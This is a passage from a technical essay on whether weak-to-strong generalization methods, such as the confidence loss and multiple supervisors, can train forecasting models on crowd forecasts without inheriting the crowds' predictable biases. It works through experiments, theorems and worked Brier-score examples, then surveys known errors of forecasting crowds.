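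In a second experiment, Burns and colleagues started from true labels and flipped as many as the weak model had got wrong. In separate versions, they flipped the labels of the longest questions, the shortest, random ones, those on which the strong ceiling was least sure, or those on which it was most confidently right. The students' results varied widely, although every set of labels was equally accurate. When the errors fell on the longest questions, the student learned them much faster than it learned a real weak model's errors. When they were random, the student often kept improving throughout training. The errors of a crowd that overrates every vivid danger would be more like those on the longest questions, because a model can detect vividness from the question.

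In the third experiment, every prompt ended with the supervisor's answer, phrased as an opinion ("I think this is correct. What do you think?", or the same with "incorrect"), so the student could easily copy it. Average PGR fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original tasks. The same problem would arise in forecasting if the student were shown the market price that also serves as its label.

### Why the confidence loss doesn't suit forecasting

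The best-known remedy for copying is the auxiliary confidence loss. (A loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce.) It rewards the student for sticking to its own answer when that answer contradicts the supervisor. In practice, it replaces the weak label with a mixture:

training target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

The weight α rises from 0 over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than plain training. It also did little to improve PGR when the supervisor's answer was in the prompt, where PGR averaged 0.046.

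Rounding is harmless on a benchmark with right answers. If a statement is true, raising its probability from 0.6 to 0.99 is an improvement, and accuracy doesn't change because both numbers count as "true". For an uncertain event, the same move makes the forecast worse. If an event has probability 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. A forecast of 1 scores 0 when the event happens and 1 when it doesn't, so its expected score is 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

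The mixture pushes the student only part of the way to 1. Suppose the crowd and the student both start at 0.6, the best attainable probability, and the student's answer is rounded up to 1. With α at 0.5, the training target is 0.8, which has an expected Brier score of 0.28. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.9 and the expected score is 0.33, which is 0.09 worse than the student's original forecast.

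The rule for rounding causes another problem. Burns and colleagues round the student's answers so that exactly half of each batch becomes 1, because half of their statements were true. In a batch of mostly unlikely events, this would turn some forecasts of 0.2 into 1. With α at 0.75, a crowd label of 0.2 would then become a target of 0.8. They say that for unbalanced data the share rounded to 1 should come from the supervisor's predictions. This would prevent the most absurd cases, but the student would still have to round its forecasts.

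Moving a forecast away from 50% can make it more accurate, which is why Metaculus used to extremise one of its forecasts. If crowds give a probability of 0.6 to events that happen 80% of the time, the target should be 0.8. But a trainer can estimate that correction from resolved questions and apply it to the labels directly, whereas the confidence loss moves forecasts by an amount that depends on α, which nobody has fitted to outcomes.

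### Replications and filtered labels

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the basic experiment on 25 language datasets, with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. Every model was almost perfect on four of the datasets, so there was no gap to close. PGR was positive on the other 21, which makes the main finding of Burns and colleagues look solid for tasks of this kind. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of the 21, but the two significance tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which is weak evidence of a benefit. The effect at similar model sizes had also been small in the original results.

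EleutherAI also tried a version that uses the student's own answer without rounding. This is still risky for forecasts because it in effect penalizes uncertainty. With equal weight on the crowd label and the penalty, a label of 0.6 would move the student to about 0.82. EleutherAI measured performance as the chance that a model scores a random true statement above a random false one. This measure couldn't have detected the problem because it depends only on the order of the scores, which can be correct even when the student is badly overconfident.

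Other researchers tried to remove bad labels before training the student. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of labels in which the supervisor was most confident, and found that this helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy. EleutherAI removed the labels that disagreed most with a simple classifier built on the student's internal state, which gave worse results than plain training.

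More recent papers report better results. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained a classifier to recognize questions the strong model can already answer. On those questions, the strong model learns from its own answers instead of the weak labels. The method consistently beat competing ones on three benchmarks. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) gave each weak label a trust score and used the scores to filter the labels. On tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, their strong models matched models trained on true labels, and sometimes did better.

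It is hard to say what a trust score should measure in forecasting. A 50% on an exam question suggests that the supervisor can't tell which answer is right, but a crowd that gives 50% on a coin toss has made the best possible forecast. Keeping only confident labels would therefore leave the student with near-certain events. It would be better to train the filter on outcomes, but it would learn only from questions that resolve quickly and would have to be reliable on those that resolve slowly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives a reason for caution, since it finds that plain training often leaves students worse than their supervisors when the kind of data changes.

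### Several supervisors

Experiments with several supervisors are closer to supervision by a crowd. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, used five small language models to supervise a larger one on science exam questions. Their simplest method takes a weighted sum of the student's losses against each supervisor's label. With the loss they used, this is equivalent to training on the weighted average of the labels, much as a trainer would use a crowd forecast.

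They also tested a Bayesian method, in which the student learns a distribution that could have produced the supervisors' differing labels, rather than a single average. This keeps some of the disagreement that a median discards.

| Supervision | PGR, plain training | PGR, with confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor (range over five) | 0.42 to 0.60 | 0.51 to 0.71 |
| Three, weighted average | 0.59 | 0.66 |
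| Three, Bayesian | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Five, weighted average | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Five, Bayesian | 0.63 | 0.83 |

With the confidence loss, the average of three supervisors did worse than the best of the three alone (0.71), so pooling isn't certain to beat the best member. The Bayesian method beat the weighted average only with the confidence loss, and the two were level with plain training. This is discouraging for forecasting, because the method's advantage seems to depend on the confidence loss, which damages calibration.

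With several supervisors, the reported performance gap recovered (PGR) is measured from each supervisor separately and then averaged. Some of it therefore comes from pooling the supervisors' labels, because a student that only copied the pooled labels would still have closed part of the gap. The student's own contribution would have to be measured against the pooled label, just as a forecasting student has to beat the crowd forecast rather than a typical member of the crowd.

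The five supervisors gave the same answer about 75% of the time, which Cui and colleagues take as a sign that the models make different mistakes and complement each other. But the supervisors were right about 71% of the time on average, and two models with that accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on only 59% of yes-or-no questions. At 75% agreement, a typical pair was wrong together on about 16% of questions, twice as often as if their errors were unrelated. A student may learn these shared errors, since averaging the supervisors' answers doesn't remove them.

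*EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trains up to five small models in sequence as a group of supervisors, giving each model more practice on what the previous one got wrong and giving more accurate models more weight. In the test, the student received true labels for easy questions but only weak labels for hard ones. This is much like the situation of a forecasting trainer, who might have outcomes for questions that resolve quickly and crowd labels for those that resolve slowly. The table gives the percentage of hard test questions that the student answered correctly.

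| Benchmark | True labels for easy questions only | Plus one supervisor's labels for hard questions | Plus the group's labels for hard questions | True labels for hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | 45.4 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 51.2 |
| Quartz (cause and effect) | 82.5 | 83.3 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| Math-mc (mathematics) | 49.0 | 55.9 | 59.7 | 60.9 |

On ARC, a single supervisor's labels for the hard questions added nothing to what the student had learned from easy ones, and the group's labels added only about one point. On the mathematics questions, weak labels helped a great deal, even though the single supervisor was right on only 33% of the hard ones. The group was right on 37%, so its student's PGR was 0.95. However, a student with no labels for hard questions would have a PGR of 0.50 by the same formula. A forecasting trainer should likewise check whether crowd labels for slow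 questions improve on training with outcomes from quick ones alone.

Building such a group requires true labels, since each new model learns from the errors of the last. A forecasting platform that weights its members by track record likewise needs resolved questions. Agrawal and colleagues also acknowledge that all these experiments are limited by using a small model in place of a person. Small language models may share errors from their training data, while human forecasters may err together because they share a news source, a fear or a market price they have all just seen.

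## Which errors in its labels does a student inherit in theory?

A flexible student trained on unlimited crowd labels learns the crowd's predictable errors but not its noise. This follows from a short calculation and agrees with Burns and colleagues' experiment with randomly flipped labels. Several theorems show that a student can do better, but each relies on an assumption that a human crowd may not satisfy.

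### The student learns the average crowd forecast

Suppose many questions look the same to the student but have different crowd forecasts. The student has to give all of them one number, s, and its average squared distance from the labels is:

average of (label − s)² = variance of the labels + (average label − s)²

Training can change only the second term, which is zero when s equals the average label. So with squared error and unlimited labels, a student flexible enough to fit each kind of question separately converges to the average crowd forecast given its inputs.

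Language models usually train on log loss instead of squared error, but the limit is the same. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) cover both with a general lemma in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*. They also recommend adding reverse cross-entropy, which is log loss with the student's prediction and the label swapped. Like the confidence loss, it rewards confident predictions, so it doesn't suit uncertain events. With equal weight on log loss and reverse cross-entropy, a label of 60% would move the student to about 69%.

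To see what convergence does to the scores, let the best attainable probability p be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and suppose the student can work out p from the question. The crowd says 0.8p + 0.1, plus or minus 0.1 at random. When p is 0.9, for example, the crowd says 0.82 on average. This pull towards 50% is a predictable error, and the random part is noise. The expected Brier scores are:

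1. The ideal forecaster says p and scores the average of p(1 − p), which is 1/6, or 0.1667.
2. The pull towards 50% moves a forecast by 0.2 × (0.5 − p). The square of this averages 0.0033.
3. The noise adds 0.1² = 0.01, so the crowd scores 0.18.
4. The student averages out the noise and converges to 0.8p + 0.1, which scores 0.17.

PGR is then (0.18 − 0.17) / (0.18 − 0.1667) = 0.75, even though the student has copied all of the crowd's bias. In this limit, PGR is the share of the crowd's excess Brier score that comes from noise, so a student that copies the bias scores near 0 only if the crowd's forecasts have almost no noise.

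| Version of the example | Crowd | Student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of ±0.1 | 0.1800 | 0.1700 | 0.75 |
| Noise of ±0.03 | 0.1709 | 0.1700 | 0.21 |
| Noise of ±0.1, with a cause that the student can see | 0.1800 | 0.1800 | 0 |

The student gives identical forecasts in the first two rows. PGR falls from 0.75 to 0.21 only because the crowd is less noisy, as it might be if more people took part. A trainer who compares PGR across platforms could therefore conclude that a student predicts events well when its PGR is high only because the crowd is noisy.

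The last row shows that whether an error acts as noise depends on the student's inputs. Suppose the crowd's forecasts are 0.1 too high after a week of frightening news and 0.1 too low after a quiet one. A student given only the question averages these errors out, but one also given the week's news can predict them and, with enough labels, will copy them. Giving a student a search tool can therefore help it both forecast the event and imitate the crowd.

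### The gain is at least the disagreement, under certain conditions

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions a student beats its supervisor by at least the average squared difference between their answers. With a crowd as supervisor:

student's excess Brier score ≤ crowd's excess Brier score − average of (student − crowd)²

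The proof is geometric, and two questions are enough to illustrate it. Suppose both have a best attainable probability of 0.3, but the crowd gives 0.2 to one and 0.5 to the other. On a graph with one axis for each question, the best attainable forecasts are at (0.3, 0.3) and the crowd's are at (0.2, 0.5). If the questions look alike to the student, it can reach only the diagonal, where both forecasts are equal. Training moves it to the point on the diagonal nearest the crowd, (0.35, 0.35).

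The line from the student's point to the crowd's meets the diagonal at a right angle. The truth is also on the diagonal, so the three points form a right triangle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the crowd's squared distance from the truth equals the student's squared distance from the truth plus the squared distance between student and crowd. Averaged over the two questions, the squared distances give 0.025 = 0.0025 + 0.0225.

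With more questions, the forecasts the student can reach form a region in a space with more axes. If the angle at the student were less than 90°, a small step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the crowd, so it wouldn't be at the nearest point. The angle must therefore be 90° or more, so the crowd's squared error is at least the sum of the other two terms.

The argument makes three assumptions about the student:

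1. Its region is convex, which means that any blend of two sets of forecasts it can reach is also within reach. This is true if training adjusts only a final linear layer, but Xu and colleagues point out that converting outputs into probabilities usually breaks it.
2. The best attainable probabilities lie inside the region.
3. Training finds the exact point in the region that is nearest the crowd.

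The theorem holds for any crowd, whatever its errors, but the guaranteed gain depends on how much of the crowd's error the student can't reproduce. If the student can reproduce the crowd forecast exactly, the nearest point is the crowd forecast itself, the disagreement is zero, and the theorem guarantees only that the student is no worse than the crowd. In the table's last row, a student that has access to the cause of every error gains nothing.

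Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the bound, with added error terms, for students that can come close to the truth but not reach it and that train on a limited sample. One term grows with the square root of the best reachable student's squared error. If that error is 0.0001, the square root is 0.01, which (leaving aside an unknown constant) is as large as the gain in the worked example. Another term shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels. This version therefore guarantees very little about differences as small as those between good forecasters.

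A trainer can measure a student's disagreement with the crowd without knowing outcomes, but disagreement can be a very poor estimate of improvement when the truth lies outside the student's region. If the student in the worked example can give only one answer to every question, it will settle on 50%. Its average squared difference from the crowd is then 0.063, which would be a large gain if disagreement measured improvement. But its excess Brier score is worse than the crowd's, at 0.083 compared with 0.013.

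Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula that covers such cases. It applies to linear students whose training takes them to the nearest point they can reach:

gain = the part of the crowd's squared error that the student can't represent − the student's own squared error if trained on the truth

For the student that always forecasts 50%, this is 0.013 − 0.083 = −0.07. If the second term is zero, the formula reduces to Charikar and colleagues' result, with the gain exactly equal to the disagreement.

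The more accurate of two crowds can therefore be the worse teacher. Suppose one crowd's forecasts are always 0.1 too high, while another's are 0.15 too high or too low at random. The first has an excess Brier score of 0.01 and the second 0.0225. But a flexible student trained on the first crowd inherits the full 0.01 excess, while one trained on the second has none. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other.

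The amount by which a student disagrees with the crowd also limits how much it can improve on the crowd. If the root-mean-square difference between their forecasts is 2 percentage points, the student's root-mean-square error can be at most 2 points lower than the crowd's. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar limit for KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It also notes that training reduces the disagreement that any improvement requires.

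Xu and colleagues drop the first two assumptions. Their bound is an average over the supervisors that chance could have produced. It guarantees a gain equal to the disagreement when the student matches the average of the supervisors that could have led to it. For a crowd, this is like rerunning the platform many times with different members. The student gains from whatever differs between the reruns, but it keeps any error that appears in every rerun, because that error is part of the average.

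### Correcting labels and extending to new cases

A student could also correct a crowd's error on one question because the crowd was right about similar ones. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study this possibility. (The first author is not the Lang of *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.) They separate two effects:

- Label correction, in which the student is more accurate than its labels on the examples that have them.
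- Coverage expansion, in which the student also does well on examples that the supervisor left unlabeled.

In their example, the supervisor is a pair of rules for judging the tone of a text. The rules label a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and leave the rest unlabeled. A student that only weighs individual words can fit these labels perfectly by using just those two words. It then repeats the rules' mistakes and has no basis for classifying texts that contain neither word. But a linear classifier built on a language model's representation of the whole text is more accurate than the rules on the texts they label, and reasonably accurate on the rest.

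In this example, a given text always gets the same label, so the mistakes aren't noise. Lang and colleagues explain how a student can correct such mistakes using neighbors, such as paraphrases of a text or texts with similar representations. Their theorem mainly requires that wrongly labeled examples have many correctly labeled neighbors and that the student usually give neighbors the same answer. Suppose ten paraphrases of a statement are true, but the supervisor labels two of them false. A student that gives all ten the same answer matches eight labels if that answer is "true" and only two if it is "false", so training favors "true". An unlabeled paraphrase gets the right answer in the same way, which is called coverage expansion.

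A student can therefore correct a crowd's mistakes only if they are isolated among similar questions that the crowd mostly gets right. If forecasters overestimate the chance of one war but judge similar conflicts well, the student may correct the error. If they overestimate the chance of every vivid danger, similar questions have bad labels too, and the student extends the bias to dangers that nobody has forecast.

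The theorem is also hard to apply to forecasts because it assumes that each example has one right answer and that fewer than half of the labels in each true class are wrong. If a perfect crowd gives 10% to events that happen 10% of the time, rounding its forecasts to yes or no labels every event "no". Those labels are wrong for all the events that happen, so even the best possible crowd fails the second condition. Learning from neighbors may still work for probabilities, but this theorem doesn't prove that it does.

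### A calibrated crowd can train an uncalibrated student

Yao and colleagues also give bounds on calibration. They measure calibration error as the average gap between the stated probabilities and the frequencies behind them. For yes-or-no questions, their upper bound amounts to:

student's calibration error ≤ crowd's calibration error + √(1 − e^(−d))

Here d is the average KL divergence between the crowd's forecasts and the student's. The lower bound is the same with a minus sign. They conclude that a student closely fitted to a poorly calibrated supervisor will be poorly calibrated too. In their tests with GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models, larger students tended to be less well calibrated. As the supervisor grew, the student's calibration error fell and then rose.

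The bound fails in a simple example, though it seems to imply that a well-calibrated crowd is safe to train on if the student stays close to it. Suppose half of all questions have a best attainable probability of 0.8 and the other half 0.2. The crowd follows a clue that points to the right group three times out of four. When the clue points to the 0.8 group, the crowd forecasts 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, and otherwise it forecasts 0.35. This crowd is perfectly calibrated, because the events it gives 65% happen 65% of the time.

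A student that can tell the two groups apart but doesn't see the clue is trained on labels for the likely events that are 0.65 three times out of four and 0.35 the rest of the time, so it converges to 0.575. It gives 57.5% to events that happen 80% of the time and, by symmetry, 42.5% to events that happen 20% of the time. Its excess Brier score is 0.051, better than the crowd's 0.068, but its calibration error is 0.225, while the crowd's is zero. With these numbers d is 0.034, so the bound would limit its calibration error to 0.184.

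The theorem therefore needs a further condition. It would be sufficient that, for every question, events happen as often among the questions with the same crowd forecast as among the questions with the same student forecast. The example fails this condition because an event with a probability of 0.8 can get a crowd forecast of 65% and a student forecast of 57.5%. Events given that crowd forecast happen 65% of the time, while events given that student forecast happen 80% of the time. A student that makes finer distinctions than its crowd will often fail the condition, and those distinctions are the reason for using a stronger student.

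Underconfidence of this kind will be common. If a calibrated crowd's forecasts differ from the best attainable probabilities, they are less spread out on average than those probabilities. A student that learns the average forecast for each true probability gives answers that are even less spread out. Such underconfidence is easier to correct than most biases. The student in the example has sorted the questions perfectly, so a trainer who knows some of the outcomes could learn to replace 57.5% with 80% and 42.5% with 20%.

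### When the supervisor has a built-in bias

Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, study a supervisor whose errors don't average out. It learns from true labels but always shrinks its predictions, much as the crowd in the worked example pulls its forecasts towards 50%. They construct problems in which a student trained to match this supervisor keeps a fixed amount of error, however many true labels the supervisor had. No setting of the student's regularization, the penalty that keeps a model simple, removes the error. These problems are worst cases, but the same pattern appeared in their simulations with small neural networks.

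Their alternative is to have the supervisor estimate the student's errors instead of the answers. Suppose the best attainable probability is 0.9, the student starts at 0.5, and the supervisor reports only 80% of whatever it measures. A student that matches its answers ends at 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.82 and stays there. If the supervisor reports errors instead, the procedure goes as follows:

1. The student is 0.4 too low. The supervisor reports 0.32, and the student moves to 0.82.
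2. The student is now 0.08 too low. The supervisor reports 0.064, and the student moves to 0.884.
3. The remaining error is 0.016. The supervisor reports 0.0128, and the student moves to 0.8968.

The student approaches 0.9 because shrinking an error of zero still gives zero. However, measuring the student's errors requires true labels, and the supervisor has to analyze new errors in every round, which a stored list of crowd forecasts can't do. A trainer could fit a simple model to the student's errors on resolved questions, but the same corrections might not suit the unresolved ones.

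*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses simple models that combine randomly chosen features to study when a student's error can fall faster than its supervisor's as the supervisor gets more data. Even with unlimited supervisor labels, the student can improve the rate only by reducing variance, the part of the error that depends on chance. If the supervisor's error is mostly bias, the student can still achieve a faster rate, but only if it has more features than the supervisor, and the supervisor's settings and the number of labels fall within narrow limits. No student can improve on the rate of a supervisor with the best possible settings. If crowds are similar, a student has the most to gain from a platform that pools its forecasts badly.

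Stopping training early can also help. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) splits the student's expected error into a bias term, which falls during training, and a variance term, which rises as the student learns its supervisor's quirks. The sum equals the supervisor's own error at the end of training, but it can be much lower partway through. This agrees with the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw in reward modeling. Early stopping might also preserve what a model learned earlier. If a model starts at the right answer, 12%, and the crowd label is 22%, stopping at 17% leaves a squared error of 0.0025, compared with 0.01 if the model matches the label. But Li and Cai's results are for students that start from zero. They note that a student with its own starting answer needs separate treatment, so the results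 don't carry over directly to a language model that has already been trained.

A crowd can also harm a student by overlooking relevant information. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyzes linear models and finds that a student copies its supervisor's error in the directions the student has learned and strongly dampens that error elsewhere. Where the supervisor misses part of the answer, the student discards information it could have used. For example, if a crowd ignored a treaty that makes war less likely, training on its labels would teach the student to ignore the treaty too.

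*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines supervisors that rely on misleading cues and proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. For forecasts, this has the same drawback as keeping only confident labels. The student can also be confident about an error it has learned.

A trainer cannot use any of these results to diagnose the problem from crowd labels alone. In the worked example, suppose the best attainable probability were 0.8p + 0.1, so that the crowd had noise but no bias. The labels and student forecasts would not change, but PGR would be 1 instead of 0.75. Li and Cai prove a stronger result by constructing two cases with identical inputs, labels and students. Training on one supervisor's labels reduces squared error by 3 in the first case and increases it by 1 in the second. Without true labels, no method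 of deciding whether training helps can be right more than half the time in both cases.

Outcomes can settle this, and Li and Cai show that the number needed depends on the size of the effect. Detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many outcomes. Their proofs cover linear students trained with squared error, and all their experiments use synthetic data. In the worked example, a trainer would need about 270 independent resolved questions for the student's expected lead over the crowd to reach twice its standard error. The ideal forecaster's lead over the student, which consists entirely of copied bias, would need about 480 to reach the same threshold.

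## What errors do forecasting crowds make, and can they be predicted from the question?

Most of the well-documented errors of forecasting crowds follow patterns that a student model can detect from a question's subject, wording or deadline. Training on crowd forecasts would therefore teach the student these errors, because predictable errors don't average out as the number of labels grows. Trainers can correct some of them in the labels before training, but nearly every correction requires outcomes from similar questions, and few of these are available for questions that take a long time to resolve.

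### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides forecasting error into three parts and explains them with a coin game. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing else should say 25%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.188.

- Information makes forecasts vary with the outcome. Someone who learns the result of the first toss says 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and scores 0.125.
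- Bias moves forecasts up or down on average. Someone who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, and scores 0.200.
- Noise makes forecasts vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Someone who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one also says 50% or 0%, but scores 0.250.

Outside such games, nobody can see what evidence a forecaster used, so the parts have to be inferred. The model gives each event a hidden score, which is the sum of all past and future evidence for and against it. The event happens if the score is above zero. Each forecaster has an estimate of the score and turns it into a probability, unaware of any bias or noise in the estimate. The three parts are then:

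bias = average estimate − average score

information = covariance of estimate and score (how far they rise and fall together)

noise = variance of estimate − information

Estimating them requires forecasts and outcomes from many questions. A Bayesian procedure starts by treating all combinations of values as equally likely, then gives more weight to those that best explain the forecasts and outcomes. Satopää and colleagues used between 87 and 191 questions for each comparison, from a tournament that the research branch of the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They coded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, and analyzed the forecasts in place 30 days before each question resolved.

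Changes happened about 19% of the time, but the estimates imply that untrained people working alone gave them an average probability of about 38%. Superforecasters had almost no bias. Removing all noise would have cut a typical forecaster's Brier score by about half. Removing bias or supplying full information would each have cut it by about a quarter. Full information here means knowing the outcome, so the reduction from supplying it includes uncertainty that no forecaster could have avoided.

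A student model can learn to overpredict change, because the wording of a question usually shows which answer would be a change. Pooling forecasts doesn't remove this error. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that averaging untrained people's forecasts improved the Brier score by 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by 0.02 by increasing bias and reducing information. Adding more people helped only slightly. A crowd label therefore contains much less noise than a single person's forecast, so the student has less to gain from averaging.

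The "noise" in this decomposition also includes errors that a student could predict, because the model applies the same bias to every question. If a crowd overestimated the chance of wars and underestimated the chance of election upsets by the same amount, its bias would be zero and both errors would count as noise, although a student could predict each from the subject. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that their noise estimate may contain systematic effects they didn't model. The finding that noise causes half of the score therefore doesn't mean training would average out half of it.

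The method also works for language models. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained versions of one model on the outcomes of 7,076 questions, each with a different scoring rule. Two versions had nearly the same Brier score on 965 new questions (0.1648 and 0.1653), but one had gained more information and the other had reduced its noise more. A trainer could compare a student with its crowd this way on resolved questions. If the student had less noise than the crowd but the same bias, it would probably be imitating the crowd.

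### Averages that lie too close to 50%

Suppose three people start from 50% and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies 60%. The mean and median of their forecasts are both 60%. But each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5, so someone who had all three would put the odds at 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best way to use the forecasters' information, even if each forecaster makes sound use of what they know.

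Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, add a second cause. If the right forecast is 90%, an error can raise it by at most 10 points but lower it by up to 90. Random errors therefore pull the mean towards 50%, though they leave the median in place. The remedy for both causes is extremizing, which raises the odds to a power:

extremized odds = (pooled odds)^a

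With a = 2, a forecast of 60% becomes 69%. Baron and colleagues looked for the best value of a on 80 questions from the first year of the intelligence tournament. They split the forecasters by self-rated expertise on each question.

| Forecasters and pooling method | Best a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Experts, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
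| Non-experts, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Non-experts, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The medians needed less extremizing than the means, as expected if random error affects only the means. But the medians still needed some, which suggests that differences in information also matter. The reported improvements are probably overstated, because Baron and colleagues chose the exponent a and measured the scores on the same questions. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* similarly objects that a freely chosen exponent gives researchers one more way to fit past data.

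A student trained on these medians would learn to be underconfident. It would give 60% instead of 77% to questions like the one in the example, and more labels wouldn't correct this. If it also averages over clues missing from its input, its forecasts will be even closer to 50% than the crowd's.

### Overpriced longshots

Betting markets tend to overprice unlikely outcomes and underprice likely ones, a pattern called the favourite-longshot bias. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) found this bias in more than 300,000 contracts on the prediction market Kalshi. Contracts priced below 10 cents won far less often than needed to break even, and their buyers lost a large part of their money on average. High-priced contracts won more often than needed to break even and earned small profits. Prices became more accurate as markets approached closing.

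A student will learn this bias if it can tell from the question that an event is unlikely, because the labels for such events are too high on average. The bias may have little effect on the Brier score. If contracts priced at 5 cents won 3% of the time, a student that repeated the price would overstate the chance by two-thirds but add only 0.0004 to its Brier score. A trainer would need about 290 independent contracts at that price for the gap between the price and the win rate to reach twice its standard error.

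The bias could be worse on questions that take years to resolve. Page and Clemen (2013) show that whether traders can profit from a mispriced contract depends partly on what they could earn by investing the money elsewhere. Suppose a contract on a world war before 2050 costs 5 cents when it should cost 1 cent. A trader can bet against the war by paying 95 cents now to collect a dollar in 2050. Even if the bet were certain to win, it would return only about 0.2% a year, so few people will bother to correct the price unless the market pays interest on the stake.

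### Herding and shared sources

Pooling works less well when forecasters copy one another or rely on the same news. If each person's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If forecasters' errors are unrelated, the variance of their average falls towards zero as the crowd grows. But if the errors have a correlation of only 0.1, the average of 3,300 people, the number who answered Metaculus' war question, is about as accurate as the average of ten independent people.

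*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* offers some indirect evidence on crowd errors. It examines crowds of ten that mix members of one team, who could discuss the questions, with people who worked alone. One pooling method extremizes because it assumes that part of any disagreement comes from different information. When nearly all members came from the same team, this method did worse than an ordinary average (taken on a transformed probability scale). Teammates had already shared much of their information, so their remaining disagreement was mostly noise, and extremizing amplified it.

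This experiment doesn't show that the teammates copied each other's mistakes. Discussion can also improve accuracy. Untrained people in teams had individual Brier scores of 0.18, compared with 0.22 for those working alone, and their forecasts had less bias and noise and more information. But the organizers had warned the teams about groupthink, and members of a public platform may take less care to avoid it.

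A student model inherits the crowd's shared errors when it can predict them from its inputs. An error caused by one week's bad poll averages out in training unless the student can also read the poll. But if the news constantly exaggerates one kind of danger, the student can predict the resulting error from the subject of the question, without seeing the news.

### Too little attention to the deadline

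People may adjust their forecasts too little for the length of time a question covers. If the yearly risk is constant, Metaculus' 22% forecast for a world war before 2050 implies about 8.5% for one before 2035. A crowd that adjusted too little for the shorter period might say 15%.

The results from the intelligence tournament don't show how common insensitivity to time is. Satopää and colleagues compare forecasts made one to 60 days before questions resolved, which measures how errors change as the resolution date approaches. To measure insensitivity to time, they would have had to ask similar people about the same event with different deadlines.

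If a crowd does make this error, a student model can learn it easily, because the deadline is in the question. The student would learn how strongly the crowd's forecasts depend on the deadline instead of how strongly the risk does, and might repeat the mistake on deadlines that nobody has forecast.

A trainer could ask the crowd about several deadlines and look for forecasts that rise too slowly as the deadline moves later. A slow rise isn't a logical contradiction, as a fall would be, because the risk may really be concentrated in the early years. The trainer also wouldn't know which forecast to change. If 22% before 2050 is right, the 2035 forecast should fall from 15% to 8.5%. If 15% before 2035 is right, the 2050 forecast should rise from 22% to about 37%.

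### Underestimating AI progress

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities both groups assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

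| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

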